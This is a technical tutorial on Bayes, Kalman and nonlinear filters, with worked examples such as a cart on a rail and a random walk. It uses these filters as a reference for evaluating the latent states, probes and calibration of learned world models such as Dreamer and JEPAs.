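# Kalman and Particle Filters as Reference Points for Judging the Internal State of Learned World Models

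## Hidden states, beliefs and learned world models

Filtering, in engineering and statistics, means estimating the present state of a changing system from noisy and usually incomplete measurements. Särkkä and Svensson (2023) list many uses in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*. A satellite-navigation receiver computes its position and velocity from the arrival times of radio signals. The guidance system of the Apollo 11 lunar module combined inertial sensors with other instruments to locate the craft. Epidemiologists can treat the true number of infected people as a hidden quantity and estimate it from imperfect case counts. Two classical tools are the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, and the particle filter, which represents its estimate as a weighted set of random samples. Both start from a mathematical model of the system that a person has written down.

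Machine-learning researchers build systems that do something similar without a hand-written model. A learned world model takes in camera images or other sensor readings, carries a set of numbers from one moment to the next, and predicts what will happen. Training determines those numbers, and nobody specifies what they represent. They might be an estimate of the world, as a filter's numbers are, or something else that happens to give good predictions.

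### A cart on a rail

Suppose a cart rolls along a straight rail. A sensor measures its position ten times a second, with an error of a few centimetres, but no sensor measures its velocity. Särkkä and Svensson use "state" to mean the set of changing variables that fully describes a system, which here are the cart's position and velocity. The state is hidden because only the position readings, called observations, are available.

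A state-space model describes such a system with two rules. The first describes how the hidden state changes. Here, the position moves on by the velocity times the elapsed time, and the velocity stays nearly the same apart from small random pushes. The second describes how each observation arises from the state. Here, the reading is the position plus a random error. A full specification also needs a starting distribution, which describes where the cart might be before the first reading. Särkkä and Svensson point out that most systems are not truly random, and that noise such as these random pushes stands in for whatever the modeller left out, such as bumps in the rail or a draught.

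The model also assumes the Markov property, which means that, given the current state, earlier states and readings don't improve a forecast of what comes next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Nonlinear Filtering* (2019) treats this as the usual minimum assumption for computing estimates one step at a time. Whether the property holds depends at least as much on the choice of state as on the cart. If the state were position alone, two carts at the two-metre mark could be rolling in opposite directions, and knowing where each had been a second earlier would greatly improve the forecast. Once the state includes velocity, the earlier position no longer helps.

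Filtering estimates the current state from all readings up to now, and prediction estimates a future state from the same readings. Smoothing estimates a past state from readings taken both before and after it, so it can use a later reading to revise an estimate of an earlier velocity. A system that has to act as events unfold can only filter and predict. Comparing it with a smoother is a little unfair, because the smoother also uses readings taken after the state it estimates.

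### Predict, then correct

The answer to a filtering problem is the belief state, a probability distribution over the current state given all observations so far. In principle, Bayes' rule gives it directly, by working out the probability of every possible history of the cart. But the history gets longer with each reading, and the calculation grows with it until it is too large for any computer. The Bayes filter avoids this by updating the previous belief, which takes the same amount of computation at every step.

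Write $x_k$ for the state at step $k$, $y_k$ for the observation, and $y_{1:k}$ for all observations up to that step. The predict step pushes the old belief through the rule for change:

$$p(x_k \mid y_{1:k-1}) = \int p(x_k \mid x_{k-1})\, p(x_{k-1} \mid y_{1:k-1})\, dx_{k-1}$$

For every state the cart might have been in, the integral works out where it could have gone, and weights the result by how probable that earlier state was. The correct step then brings in the new reading by Bayes' rule:

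$$p(x_k \mid y_{1:k}) = \frac{p(y_k \mid x_k)\, p(x_k \mid y_{1:k-1})}{Z_k}$$

States that make the reading likely gain probability and the others lose it. The constant $Z_k$ only makes the total come to one.

A filter also uses these two steps to estimate a velocity that no sensor measures. The predict step moves the cart to a different position for each candidate velocity. If the next position reading is further along the rail than most of these predictions, the correct step gives more weight to the faster candidates. A few readings usually narrow the range of likely velocities considerably.

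Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, work through a small example. A robot stands in a corridor of four squares, numbered west to east. It can recognise square 3, the goal, but the other three look identical. A command to move east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west; if a wall blocks the move, the robot stays put. At first the robot is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east, the prediction step gives probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 for the four squares. The robot does not see the goal, so the correction step sets the probability of square 3 to zero and rescales those of squares 1, 2 and 4 to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east, again with no goal in sight, these become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now probably at the eastern wall, although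 every observation looked the same.

The integral can't be solved exactly for most systems. The main exceptions are systems with a finite number of states, like the corridor, and linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the Bayes filter becomes the Kalman filter. To forecast further ahead, one repeats the predict step without the correction, as *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) notes. The counterpart in a learned world model is a rollout, in which the model runs forward from its own predictions without new observations.

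### Why the belief can replace the past

Once the filter has computed a belief, it can throw the old readings away. The reason is the Markov property. The probability of any future run of observations is an average over the states the system might be in now:

$$p(y_{k+1:k+n} \mid y_{1:k}) = \int p(y_{k+1:k+n} \mid x_k)\, p(x_k \mid y_{1:k})\, dx_k$$

Given the current state, the first factor under the integral does not depend on the past, so the past enters only through the second factor, the belief. Two different histories that lead to the same belief therefore lead to the same forecasts at every horizon. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. If an agent's actions also affect the system, the same argument holds with the actions added to both rules and to the history.

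The whole distribution is needed, though, not just its peak. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an office robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Its most probable location alone omits the most important fact, that it should go and read a sign. The problem is milder for the cart. Two filters may give the same best estimate of its position, but if one has much greater uncertainty, it should change its estimate much more when the next reading arrives.

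Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates a standard theorem that when the rules for change, observation and reward are known, an exact belief state is enough to compute the best achievable reward as well as to predict observations. Kim treats the exact belief state as the ideal that recurrent world models approximate. Experiments are needed to determine how closely a particular model approximates it.

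### Learned world models

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, complains that researchers use it inconsistently, sometimes for an explicit model of how an environment changes and sometimes for any internal representation that captures regularities. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, accepts nearly all of these uses. The comparison with a filter suits the narrower sense, close to Kim's, of a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions, by updating a latent state. "Latent state" here means the model's internal variables, whereas in a state-space model it means the hidden variables themselves. The two are easy to confuse, and Zhu warns against doing so because the model builds its latent state from observations, and that state is not guaranteed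 to match the environment's state one-to-one.

Recurrent state-space models are one large family. The best-known examples are the Dreamer systems, and Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. At each step a recurrent network updates a running summary from the previous summary, the previous latent variables and the last action. From that summary alone, the model predicts the latent variables that should go with the next image. When the image arrives, an encoder computes them again with the image taken into account. Training pulls the two versions together, and it also makes a decoder rebuild the image from the latent state. The order of operations looks a lot like predict and correct, but that is a resemblance in layout, and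 it does not show that the numbers form a belief. The rebuilding of images does give some reason to expect rich contents: as *MuDreamer* (2024) puts it in describing Dreamer, all information about the observations has to pass through the hidden state. (*MuDreamer* itself goes on to drop reconstruction, so the requirement is not universal even among Dreamer's relatives.)

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) do not reconstruct the image. An encoder turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a predictor forecasts the embedding of a later observation. The model therefore need not use capacity on details such as the exact texture of a carpet. However, the encoder can collapse, giving every observation the same embedding, which is perfectly predictable but carries no information. To discourage this, designers add a term to the training objective that keeps the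 embeddings spread out. Even without full collapse, Zhu notes, a representation may keep what is easy to predict and lose what matters for planning. A JEPA's training therefore gives less reason than Dreamer's to assume that the state retains a given physical quantity.

### Probes and ground truth

Researchers usually test what a model's internal state encodes by training a probe, a small model that takes the state as input and is trained to predict a known quantity. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) used linear probes to decode a player's vertical position, velocity and rotation angle from a network's hidden state. Researchers fit the probe on some examples and score it on others, often with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. Both steps require the true values, so much of this work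 uses simulators, where the program that generates the images also stores the exact position and mass of every object, a record that real video lacks.

Probes have to be simple, because a large enough probe could compute the cart's velocity from a state that only stored the last few readings, and its success would then reveal little about what the world model had computed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore restricts the probe to a class of simple functions fixed in advance, usually linear ones. It also requires that no equally simple function can extract the quantity from the raw input, since otherwise finding it in the internal state would be no evidence that the network learned it.

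A low score needs a separate check because the sensors may never have carried the information. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, study a simulated robot finger that pushes objects of varying mass, drag and stiffness. Before probing any world model, they train a separate network to estimate each quantity from the raw observations and use its accuracy as a reference. A model could exceed this reference, since it is only what one reasonable estimator achieved, but using it avoids marking the model down for poor sensors.

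### Four questions to keep apart

The question of whether a model "understands" the cart combines at least four questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Whether a model predicts well is the easiest question to test and probably the least informative about its internal state. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and few people would say it contained a model of the game. Similarly, if every cart in the training data rolls at about half a metre per second, a model that always assumes that speed will predict well until someone pushes a cart harder.

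Readout measures whether a learned world model's state contains a given quantity, by how accurately a probe can recover it. A good score for velocity shows that the state contains velocity in accessible form, but not that anything downstream uses it.

Forecast dependence measures whether a model's forecasts use a quantity by comparing how much the forecasts change with it to how much the real outcome does. Tan and colleagues express this as a ratio of slopes, which is 1 when the forecast varies with, say, drag exactly as the physics does, and 0 when it does not vary with drag at all. They stress that readout and use are different properties, since a probe can extract a quantity that the forecasts don't use, and forecasts can depend on a quantity that no linear probe finds.

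One test of a model's internal state is whether its stated uncertainty matches its errors. An estimator that gives 95% intervals for the cart's position is calibrated at that level if about 95% of those intervals contain the true position. Measuring accuracy is not enough, because a model can be accurate on average and still report far too little uncertainty when it is wrong. Calibration can't be checked for a model that outputs only a single best guess, since it reports no uncertainty.

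### What a filter offers as a reference

For the cart's filter, most of these answers are available without an experiment. No probe is needed to find the velocity, because the person who wrote the model made it one of the numbers in the state. The rule for change shows how the filter's forecasts depend on it. If the written model is correct and the Bayes filter is computed exactly, the belief is the true distribution of the state given the readings, and its mean has the smallest expected squared error that any method could reach from the same readings. The score of a network trained on data from such a system can therefore be compared with a provable best, which is rare in machine learning.

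The proviso about the written model matters. If the rail slopes and the modeller assumed it was level, the filter can give a wrong estimate with a small uncertainty, and a network trained on real readings may well be more accurate. A network also doesn't have to store its estimate in the filter's format. It could store two different mixtures of position and velocity from which both can be recovered exactly. This would lose no information, but the network would fail a number-by-number comparison with the filter.

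## What the Kalman filter guarantees, and on which assumptions

The Kalman filter is the Bayes filter for a system whose two rules are linear and whose noise is Gaussian. The belief is then always a bell curve, described completely by a mean and a variance (or, with several hidden variables, by a list of means and a covariance matrix). This reduces the integral over all possible states to a few lines of matrix arithmetic.

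In 1942, 18 years before Kalman's solution, work on anti-aircraft fire control led Norbert Wiener to find the best linear way to extract a signal from its noisy past (Kailath, 1974, *A View of Three Decades of Linear Filtering Theory*). Wiener assumed that the statistics of signal and noise never change and that the record stretches back indefinitely. Kalman and Bucy (1961) describe the newer approach as a combination of two well-known ideas: describing a system by how its state moves from one moment to the next, and treating linear filtering as a geometric projection. The resulting filter no longer needed unchanging statistics, and a digital computer could run it one reading at a time.

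### The model and the two steps

The linear-Gaussian model has one equation for each rule:

$$x_k = F x_{k-1} + w_k, \qquad y_k = H x_k + v_k$$

The transition matrix $F$ moves the state forward by one step, and the observation matrix $H$ turns a state into the reading that a perfect sensor would give. The process noise $w_k$ has covariance $Q$, and the measurement noise $v_k$ has covariance $R$. Both average zero, and each new value is independent of earlier values, of the other noise and of the starting state, which has mean $m_0$ and covariance $P_0$. For the cart on its rail, with position and velocity as the state and a time step of $\Delta = 0.1$ seconds,

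$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \Delta \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of $F$ adds velocity times elapsed time to the position. $H$ picks out the position, because that is all the sensor measures.

Suppose that after the previous reading the belief has mean $m_{k-1}$ and covariance $P_{k-1}$. A linear function of a Gaussian quantity is again Gaussian, so the predict step only has to work out a new mean and covariance:

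$$m_k^- = F m_{k-1}, \qquad P_k^- = F P_{k-1} F^\top + Q$$

The minus sign marks values from before the new reading. The first term of the covariance carries the old uncertainty through the dynamics, and $Q$ adds the uncertainty from the latest random push. For the cart, if the errors in position and velocity start out uncorrelated and the velocity error has variance $b$, the prediction gives them a covariance of $\Delta b$, because a cart that is faster than estimated will also be further along than estimated.

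For the update, Anderson and Moore (1979), in *Optimal Filtering*, use a standard fact about jointly Gaussian quantities. Learning the value of one shifts the expected value of the other by their covariance, divided by the variance of the first, times the surprise. Here the covariance between state and reading is $P_k^- H^\top$, and the variance of the reading is $H P_k^- H^\top + R$. Substituting these gives

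$$e_k = y_k - H m_k^-, \qquad S_k = H P_k^- H^\top + R, \qquad K_k = P_k^- H^\top S_k^{-1}$$

$$m_k = m_k^- + K_k e_k, \qquad P_k = P_k^- - K_k H P_k^-$$

The innovation $e_k$ is the difference between the reading and the filter's prediction of it, and $S_k$ is how much the filter expects that difference to vary. The gain $K_k$ sets how far the innovation moves the estimate. If the sensor measures a single hidden quantity directly, so that $H = 1$, the update is a weighted average:

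$$m_k = (1 - K_k)\, m_k^- + K_k\, y_k, \qquad K_k = \frac{P_k^-}{P_k^- + R}$$

A noisy sensor makes $R$ large and the gain small, so the estimate stays near the prediction. An uncertain prediction increases the gain, which moves the estimate closer to the reading. The cart's gain has one entry for position and one for velocity. The velocity entry is the covariance between position and velocity divided by $S_k$. That covariance is positive, so a reading ahead of the prediction also raises the velocity estimate.

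None of the equations for $P_k$, $S_k$ and $K_k$ contains a reading. Anderson and Moore point out that one can therefore compute every gain and covariance before the filter runs, unless the matrices depend on earlier readings, and that this is unusual outside linear problems. The stated uncertainty therefore does not respond to how well the filter is doing. If somebody kicks the cart, the innovation is huge and the estimate jumps, but the stated variance is the same as it would have been without the kick. This is correct if the model's assumptions hold, but the variance would not reveal that they had failed, which is a reason to look at the innovations.

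### What the theorem states

If the noise and the starting state are Gaussian and the model is right, the true distribution of $x_k$ given all readings so far is Gaussian with mean $m_k$ and covariance $P_k$. The mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian, so the pair is the exact belief state. No estimator based on the same readings, linear or not, has a smaller expected squared error than $m_k$.

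Without Gaussian noise, the guarantee is weaker. The filter is still the best linear estimator as long as the noises have zero mean, are uncorrelated over time and with each other and the starting state, and have the stated covariances. This means that no other weighted sum of the readings, plus a constant, has a smaller expected squared error. Anderson and Moore prove this first for filters with the same structure as Kalman's, then for all linear estimators.

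The proof relies on the fact that the error of the best linear estimate is uncorrelated with every reading used to compute it, which Kailath calls the orthogonality property. If the error were correlated with one of the readings, adding a small multiple of that reading to the estimate would cancel part of the error, so the estimate would not have been the best.

Under the weaker version, a nonlinear estimator may outperform the Kalman filter. Suppose the cart's random pushes are nearly always zero, but occasionally a hammer hits it. A filter with the correct variance for these pushes assumes the disturbance is spread evenly over time, so it reacts too much to sensor noise on most steps and too little after a blow. A nonlinear method could do much better by treating small and large innovations differently. The covariance $P_k$ is still the correct average of the squared error over all the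 runs that might have happened, but it is generally no longer the uncertainty given this particular run's readings. A 95% interval computed from it under a Gaussian assumption will not necessarily contain the truth 95% of the time.

Both versions of the guarantee assume that the written model is correct. *Optimization or Architecture* (Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor, 2023) lists the conditions: $F$ and $H$ must be the true matrices and must not depend on the state, the noise must be independent from step to step with known covariances, and the starting mean and covariance must be right. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021), omits Gaussian noise from the conditions, which is valid if the Kalman filter is compared only with other linear filters.

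The earlier paper also shows how easily a condition can fail without anyone noticing. Its example is a radar whose errors in range and angle are independent at every reading. The filter, however, works in ordinary $x, y, z$ coordinates. If the radar's only error is in range and the target flies low, nearly all of the converted error lies in the horizontal plane, and it goes on doing so for as long as the target stays low. The errors now share a pattern over time, which the filter's model rules out, and the only thing the designer did was choose a coordinate system. (One can also tune $Q$ and $R$ for accuracy instead of matching them to the noise, which matters when comparing filters with neural networks.)

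### A random walk

The simplest useful example has a single hidden number that takes a random step each time, so $F = H = 1$. Let the process variance be 1 and the measurement variance 2. After a few readings the filter settles into a steady state, where the variance added by each prediction equals the variance removed by each update. Writing $p$ for the predicted variance, this requires

$$p = \frac{2p}{p+2} + 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p^2 - p - 2 = 0$$

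The only positive solution is $p = 2$. The gain is $2/(2+2) = 1/2$ and the updated variance is 1. The starting uncertainty soon stops mattering. From an initial variance of 100, the first four updates give variances of about 1.96, 1.19, 1.05 and 1.01. If the filter predicts 10 and the sensor reads 14, the innovation is 4, and the filter adds half of it to the prediction to get a new estimate of 12.

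Suppose the designer multiplies both noise variances in the filter by ten, to 10 and 20, but the system itself stays the same. The steady predicted variance becomes 20, and the gain is still $20/(20+20) = 1/2$, so a prediction of 10 with a reading of 14 still gives 12. Every later estimate is also unchanged, because the gain depends only on the ratio of the two variances. But the updated variance is now 10, although the true expected squared error is still 1. The filter's 95% interval therefore extends about 6.2 units either side of the estimate, when about 2 units would be enough for 95% coverage. Dividing both variances by ten would instead give an interval of about 0.6 units either side, which would contain the truth only about 46% of the time.

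Correct estimates do not show that the stated uncertainty is correct, because the estimates alone contain no information about the scale of the noise. The recursion here averages the last estimate with the new reading, and someone could find that rule by trial and error without knowing either variance.

A designer who is unsure of the noise can err on the safe side by overestimating it. Anderson and Moore give a result, which they credit to Heffes and Nishimura, for the case where $F$ and $H$ are correct. If $Q$, $R$ and $P_0$ are all at least as large as their true values, the stated covariance is at least as large as the actual one, so the filter may be inaccurate but will not be overconfident. The guarantee fails if any of the three is too small. Setting the process variance of the random walk to zero is the extreme case, and leads to what engineers call divergence. With no information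 about the starting point, the estimate is then the plain average of all readings. After 300 readings, the stated variance is $2/300$, or about 0.007, but the true expected squared error is about 100 because the hidden number has kept changing.

### Tests on the innovations

A running filter has no access to the true state, but it does have the innovations. If the model is right, the theorem guarantees that they have mean zero and covariance $S_k$, and that they are white, meaning that innovations at different times are uncorrelated. Whiteness follows from the orthogonality property. If an innovation were partly predictable from an earlier one, the filter's prediction would have left out information contained in the earlier readings.

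The whiteness test checks for such leftovers by measuring the correlation between innovations at different times. In the random walk with true variances 1 and 2, a filter with a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.5 responds too slowly. When the hidden number moves up, the prediction stays below it for several steps, and the innovations over those steps tend to be positive. The correlation between successive innovations is 0.4. A filter with a gain of 0.8 overreacts to sensor noise, so the next innovation tends to have the opposite sign, and the correlation is about −0.26. With a gain of 0.5, the correlation is zero.

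Mehra (1970), in *On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering*, proposed a test of this kind for systems with constant matrices and noise statistics, and a way to estimate $Q$ and $R$ when the filter fails the test. Alspach (1972), in *Comments on 'On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering'*, found that the test needed a modification. In principle, the test must check correlations at every time lag, but Anderson and Moore prove that when only the gain is in doubt, checking as many lags as the state has variables is enough, which means a single lag for the random walk.

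Whiteness says nothing about scale. The filter with both variances ten times too large has the right gain, so its innovations are the same numbers as the correct filter's and are just as white. Catching it takes a second test, based on the normalised innovation squared:

$$\text{NIS}_k = e_k^\top S_k^{-1} e_k$$

For a correct model, the average NIS equals the number of measurements in each reading, which is 1 here. The actual variance of the random walk's innovations is $2 + 2 = 4$. The correct filter computes a variance of 4, so its NIS averages 1. The inflated filter computes $20 + 20 = 40$, so its NIS averages $4/40 = 0.1$. We can therefore detect the error without knowing the true state.

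If the noise is Gaussian, the NIS follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. Piché (2014), in *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency*, describes a test based on this distribution, from a tracking textbook by Yaakov Bar-Shalom and colleagues. A single NIS value in either tail is only weak evidence against the model, so they recommend averaging over several consecutive steps. Over 50 steps of the random walk, the average should fall between about 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of cases. An inflated filter with an average near 0.1 would fall far below that range.

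Without averaging, the test is much better at finding noise that the designer understated than noise that the designer overstated. Piché simulated a target with position and velocity over 100 steps and varied the true noise while the filter's settings stayed fixed. When the settings were right, the single-step test flagged 5% of steps, as it should. It flagged 27% when the true process variance was ten times larger than the filter assumed, and 29% when the true measurement variance was ten times larger. When the true variance was ten times smaller than assumed, it flagged 2% for process noise and 3% for measurement noise, fewer than with the correct settings. Overstated noise is harder to detect because small squared innovations are common even when the settings are right.

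Adding sensors made errors in the assumed measurement noise easier to detect, but hardly helped with process noise. With five independent measurements at each step, the detection rate was 95% for understated measurement noise and 56% for overstated measurement noise. For process noise, the rates were 28% when it was understated and 2% when it was overstated, hardly any better than before. The five measurements can be compared with one another at each step, which helps reveal measurement noise, but they all measure the same moving target, so they add little information about how randomly it moves. The exact percentages are rough because they come from short simulated runs, but the difference between the two kinds of noise is too large to be explained by that.

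The NIS can average 1 even when the filter's error variance is wrong. Suppose the designer of the random-walk filter attributes to sensor noise some variation that comes from the hidden number, and enters a process variance of 0.2 and a measurement variance of 4. The gain is then 0.2. The computed and actual innovation variances are both 5, so the NIS averages exactly 1. Yet the computed error variance is 0.8, while the true figure is 2. Only the correlation between successive innovations reveals the error.

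### Tests that need the true state

In a simulation, or with a much better reference instrument, one can test the state estimate itself. The normalised estimation error squared is

$$\text{NEES}_k = (x_k - m_k)^\top P_k^{-1} (x_k - m_k)$$

and for a calibrated filter it averages the number of state variables. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) describes NEES and NIS as the measures that target trackers often use to evaluate an imperfect model. Satellite operators do something similar: *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-Squared Statistic* covers the tuning of a filter that supports the Aqua and Aura satellites, using a chi-squared statistic to judge whether the stated covariances are realistic given the errors in its predictions. One practical difference from the NIS is that state errors persist from step to step even in a correct filter. A hundred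 consecutive NEES values therefore contain less information than a hundred independent ones, and it is better to average across many separate runs.

NEES can detect an error that doesn't show up in the innovations. Suppose the random walk's sensor always reads 3 units too high and the designer doesn't know it. The filter then tracks the hidden number plus 3. A random walk shifted by a constant is still a random walk, so after the first few steps the innovations are white with mean zero, and the NIS averages 1. But the estimates are 3 units too high on average, and the NEES averages 10.

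The table gives the steady-state values for the four filters, all applied to a random walk with true variances 1 and 2.

| Filter | Gain | Stated variance | Actual mean squared error | Correlation of successive innovations | Mean NIS | Mean NEES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both variances ten times too large | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variances set to 0.2 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
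| Correct variances, sensor reads 3 too high | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

NEES compares errors with stated uncertainty, so it does not measure accuracy. An estimator with a gain of 0.2 and a correctly stated variance of 2 would have an average NEES of 1 but twice the minimum mean squared error. A forecast that started from a known position, used no readings and increased its stated variance by 1 at each step would also have an average NEES of 1, although its errors would soon be much larger. The average can also hide errors that offset each other, such as a stated variance that is too large for position and too small for velocity. Checking each variable separately, and looking at the whole distribution of NEES values as well as the mean, will find some of these.

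In practice engineers rarely know the noise covariances in advance, and recovering them from the innovations is harder than the random walk makes it look. Zhang, Sidoti and colleagues (2020), in *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering*, note that fifty years of work had produced few reliable algorithms and that researchers still disagreed about when the readings determine the covariances at all. (Bar-Shalom is one of the co-authors, so this is not an outsider's complaint.)

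### Observability

The miscalibrated sensor is an instance of a more general limit. A linear system is observable if, with the noise switched off, a long enough run of readings determines the starting state uniquely. For a state with $n$ variables there is a simple check, which is whether the stacked matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} H \\ HF \\ \vdots \\ HF^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank $n$, meaning that its rows contain $n$ independent pieces of information about the state. For the cart with a position sensor the rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, \Delta)$. They are different, so two exact position readings give both position and velocity. If the cart had only a speedometer, both rows would be $(0, 1)$. Two carts rolling at the same speed, one two metres ahead of the other, would then produce identical readings for ever, and no method of processing those readings could tell them apart.

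A correctly specified filter reports a sensible variance in such a case. If the speedometer cart's starting position has a variance of 4 square metres and is unrelated to its velocity, the filter's variance for the position never falls below 4, however many readings arrive. It slowly grows, because small errors in velocity add up.

The sensor offset becomes visible in the same way once the designer adds it to the state as a second unknown. Each reading is now the hidden number plus the offset plus noise, so the rows of the matrix are both $(1, 1)$ and the readings determine only the sum. If the designer gives the hidden number and the offset a starting variance of 100 each, then after many readings the filter gives a variance of about 1 for the sum but still about 50 for each part. The two parts have a strong negative correlation, so if the hidden number is higher than estimated, the offset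 must be lower than estimated by nearly the same amount. The readings narrow the uncertainty about the sum, but the split between the two parts comes entirely from the starting distribution that the designer entered.

This is also why a confident starting distribution can be dangerous. Suppose the designer of the speedometer cart enters a starting variance of 0.01, but the cart is really two metres from the starting estimate. The filter then begins with a small variance around a wrong position, and no later reading will reveal the error, because the innovations depend only on how well the filter predicts speed. The theorem still holds, since it assumes that the starting mean and covariance are correct, but neither innovation test can detect that this assumption is false.

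Good innovations do not guarantee a good state estimate. Boozer and McDaniel (1972), in *On innovation sequence testing of the Kalman filter*, showed that white innovations are not sufficient for an optimal filter, and confirmed it with simulations. Anderson and Moore later set out conditions under which whiteness is enough. For Gaussian data, a predictor's estimates of the *readings* are optimal if its errors are white with zero mean and the readings can be reconstructed from those errors. For the estimate of the *state* to be optimal too, they also require that the system be observable and that $F$ and $H$ be fixed in advance. If $F$ and $H$ are not fixed, they say, the state estimation problem is ill defined, because the state's coordinates are unspecified.

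### Where the state gets its meaning

The filter's interpretation depends entirely on that second requirement, which is easy to overlook because anyone building a Kalman filter has already written down $F$ and $H$. Anderson and Moore redraw the filter as a copy of the original system, with the innovation, multiplied by the gain, as an extra input that steers the copy towards the real system. The first number in the cart's filter is a position because the designer's model lists position first, and the second is a velocity because the designer wrote a $\Delta$ in the top right-hand corner of $F$. The arithmetic would be the same if the random walk represented the temperature of a furnace or the price of wheat. The predictions and innovations would also stay the same if the designer used mixtures of position and velocity instead and adjusted the matrices to match.

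Zhu draws the same boundary when classifying sequential decision-making problems, placing filtering under known dynamics and system identification (learning a system's rules from data) under unknown dynamics. The Kalman filter estimates the cart's position and velocity, but it does not discover that these are the quantities to estimate, because a designer has already specified them in the model.

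## Linearised filters and particle filters for nonlinear systems

Many real sensors are nonlinear, including any radar whose range and angle readings have to be converted to map coordinates. The designer can still write down both rules of the state-space model, and the predict and correct steps still define one correct belief. But that belief is no longer a bell curve, and in general no fixed-length list of numbers describes it exactly.

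### Why the formula runs out

Take a single hidden number $x$ whose current belief is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. A sensor measures its square, with noise of variance 1. After a reading $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid y) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{8} - \frac{(y - x^2)^2}{2}\right)$$

The exponent contains $x^4$, whereas the exponent of a bell curve has no power above $x^2$. A computer can handle one such update by evaluating the curve at a few hundred points. But each further predict step spreads the curve out through the dynamics, each correct step multiplies in another likelihood, and the expression gets longer with every reading. Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, note that such problems have no general closed-form solution.

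A grid of points works well for one hidden variable, but not for many. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid for a target with two position and two velocity coordinates needs 100 million points. Most practical filters therefore either approximate the belief with a Gaussian or represent it with random samples.

### Keeping the belief Gaussian

*A Gaussian Sum Filter for Unifying Gaussian and Particle Filters* (Tsampourakis and Elvira, 2026) describes the procedure that the Gaussian filters share. Before a reading arrives, the filter computes the reading's mean and variance $S$, and the covariance $C$ between the state and the reading. It then applies the Kalman update with gain $C/S$. If the sensor is nonlinear, these quantities are averages of a nonlinear function over a Gaussian distribution, and the filters differ mainly in how they approximate these averages.

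The extended Kalman filter replaces the curve with its tangent at the current estimate $m$. If $h$ is the sensor's function, $h'(m)$ its slope there and $P$ the variance of the state, then

$$C = P\,h'(m), \qquad S = h'(m)^2 P + R$$

The extended Kalman filter also linearises the dynamics in the predict step. The Apollo programme relied on this filter, and it works well when the functions it linearises are nearly straight across the range of states that the belief covers. Because it ignores curvature, it loses the Kalman filter's guarantees of an optimal estimate and a correct variance. The slope also depends on the estimate, so a bad estimate leads to a bad gain and a bad variance at the next step.

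The unscented Kalman filter uses a set of points instead of a slope. For a state with $n$ variables, it picks $2n+1$ points, one at the mean and the rest in pairs on either side of it, spaced according to the covariance. It passes each point through the actual function and computes the three quantities from the results. This captures some of the curvature with a modest amount of computation, but the filter still keeps only a mean and a covariance, so it cannot represent a belief with two peaks.

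Models of the atmosphere can also be very large, with millions of variables, and a full covariance matrix for a million variables has a trillion entries. Instead of computing that matrix, the ensemble Kalman filter runs a limited number of complete simulated states through the full nonlinear model and estimates the covariances it needs from their spread. It then uses a Kalman gain to adjust each member of the ensemble to the new reading. Slivinski and Snyder, in *Exploring Practical Estimates of the Ensemble Size Necessary for Particle Filters*, describe a version that adds fresh simulated noise to the reading for each member, because the spread would otherwise be too small. Small ensembles also contain chance correlations between distant places. Forecasters usually suppress these correlations, and often widen the spread artificially as well.

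Slivinski and Snyder ran this filter with 1,000 members on a 100-variable toy model of the atmosphere. It remained stable, but with the most precise sensors the mean squared forecast error was 0.0021, nearly twice the stated variance of 0.0011.

Adding ensemble members does not remove the ensemble Kalman filter's Gaussian assumption. *An Optimal Transport Formulation of the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2019) notes that even with infinitely many members, the filter is exact only for linear-Gaussian problems. Snyder shows a practical consequence in *Performance Bounds for Particle Filters in High Dimensions*, where an ensemble filter produced negative humidity in an atmospheric model. A mean and a covariance do not specify a quantity's limits, such as humidity's lower bound of zero.

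### A sensor that measures the square

The squared sensor shows how a Gaussian filter can fail completely. If it reads 4, the state is probably near 2 or −2, and the two are equally likely. The exact belief has peaks at about ±1.97, each with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Its mean is 0, where the density is about 1,800 times lower than at the peaks.

The slope of $x^2$ at 0 is 0, so the extended filter computes $C = 0$ and a gain of 0. After the reading, its belief still has mean 0 and variance 4. A reading of 40 would give the same result.

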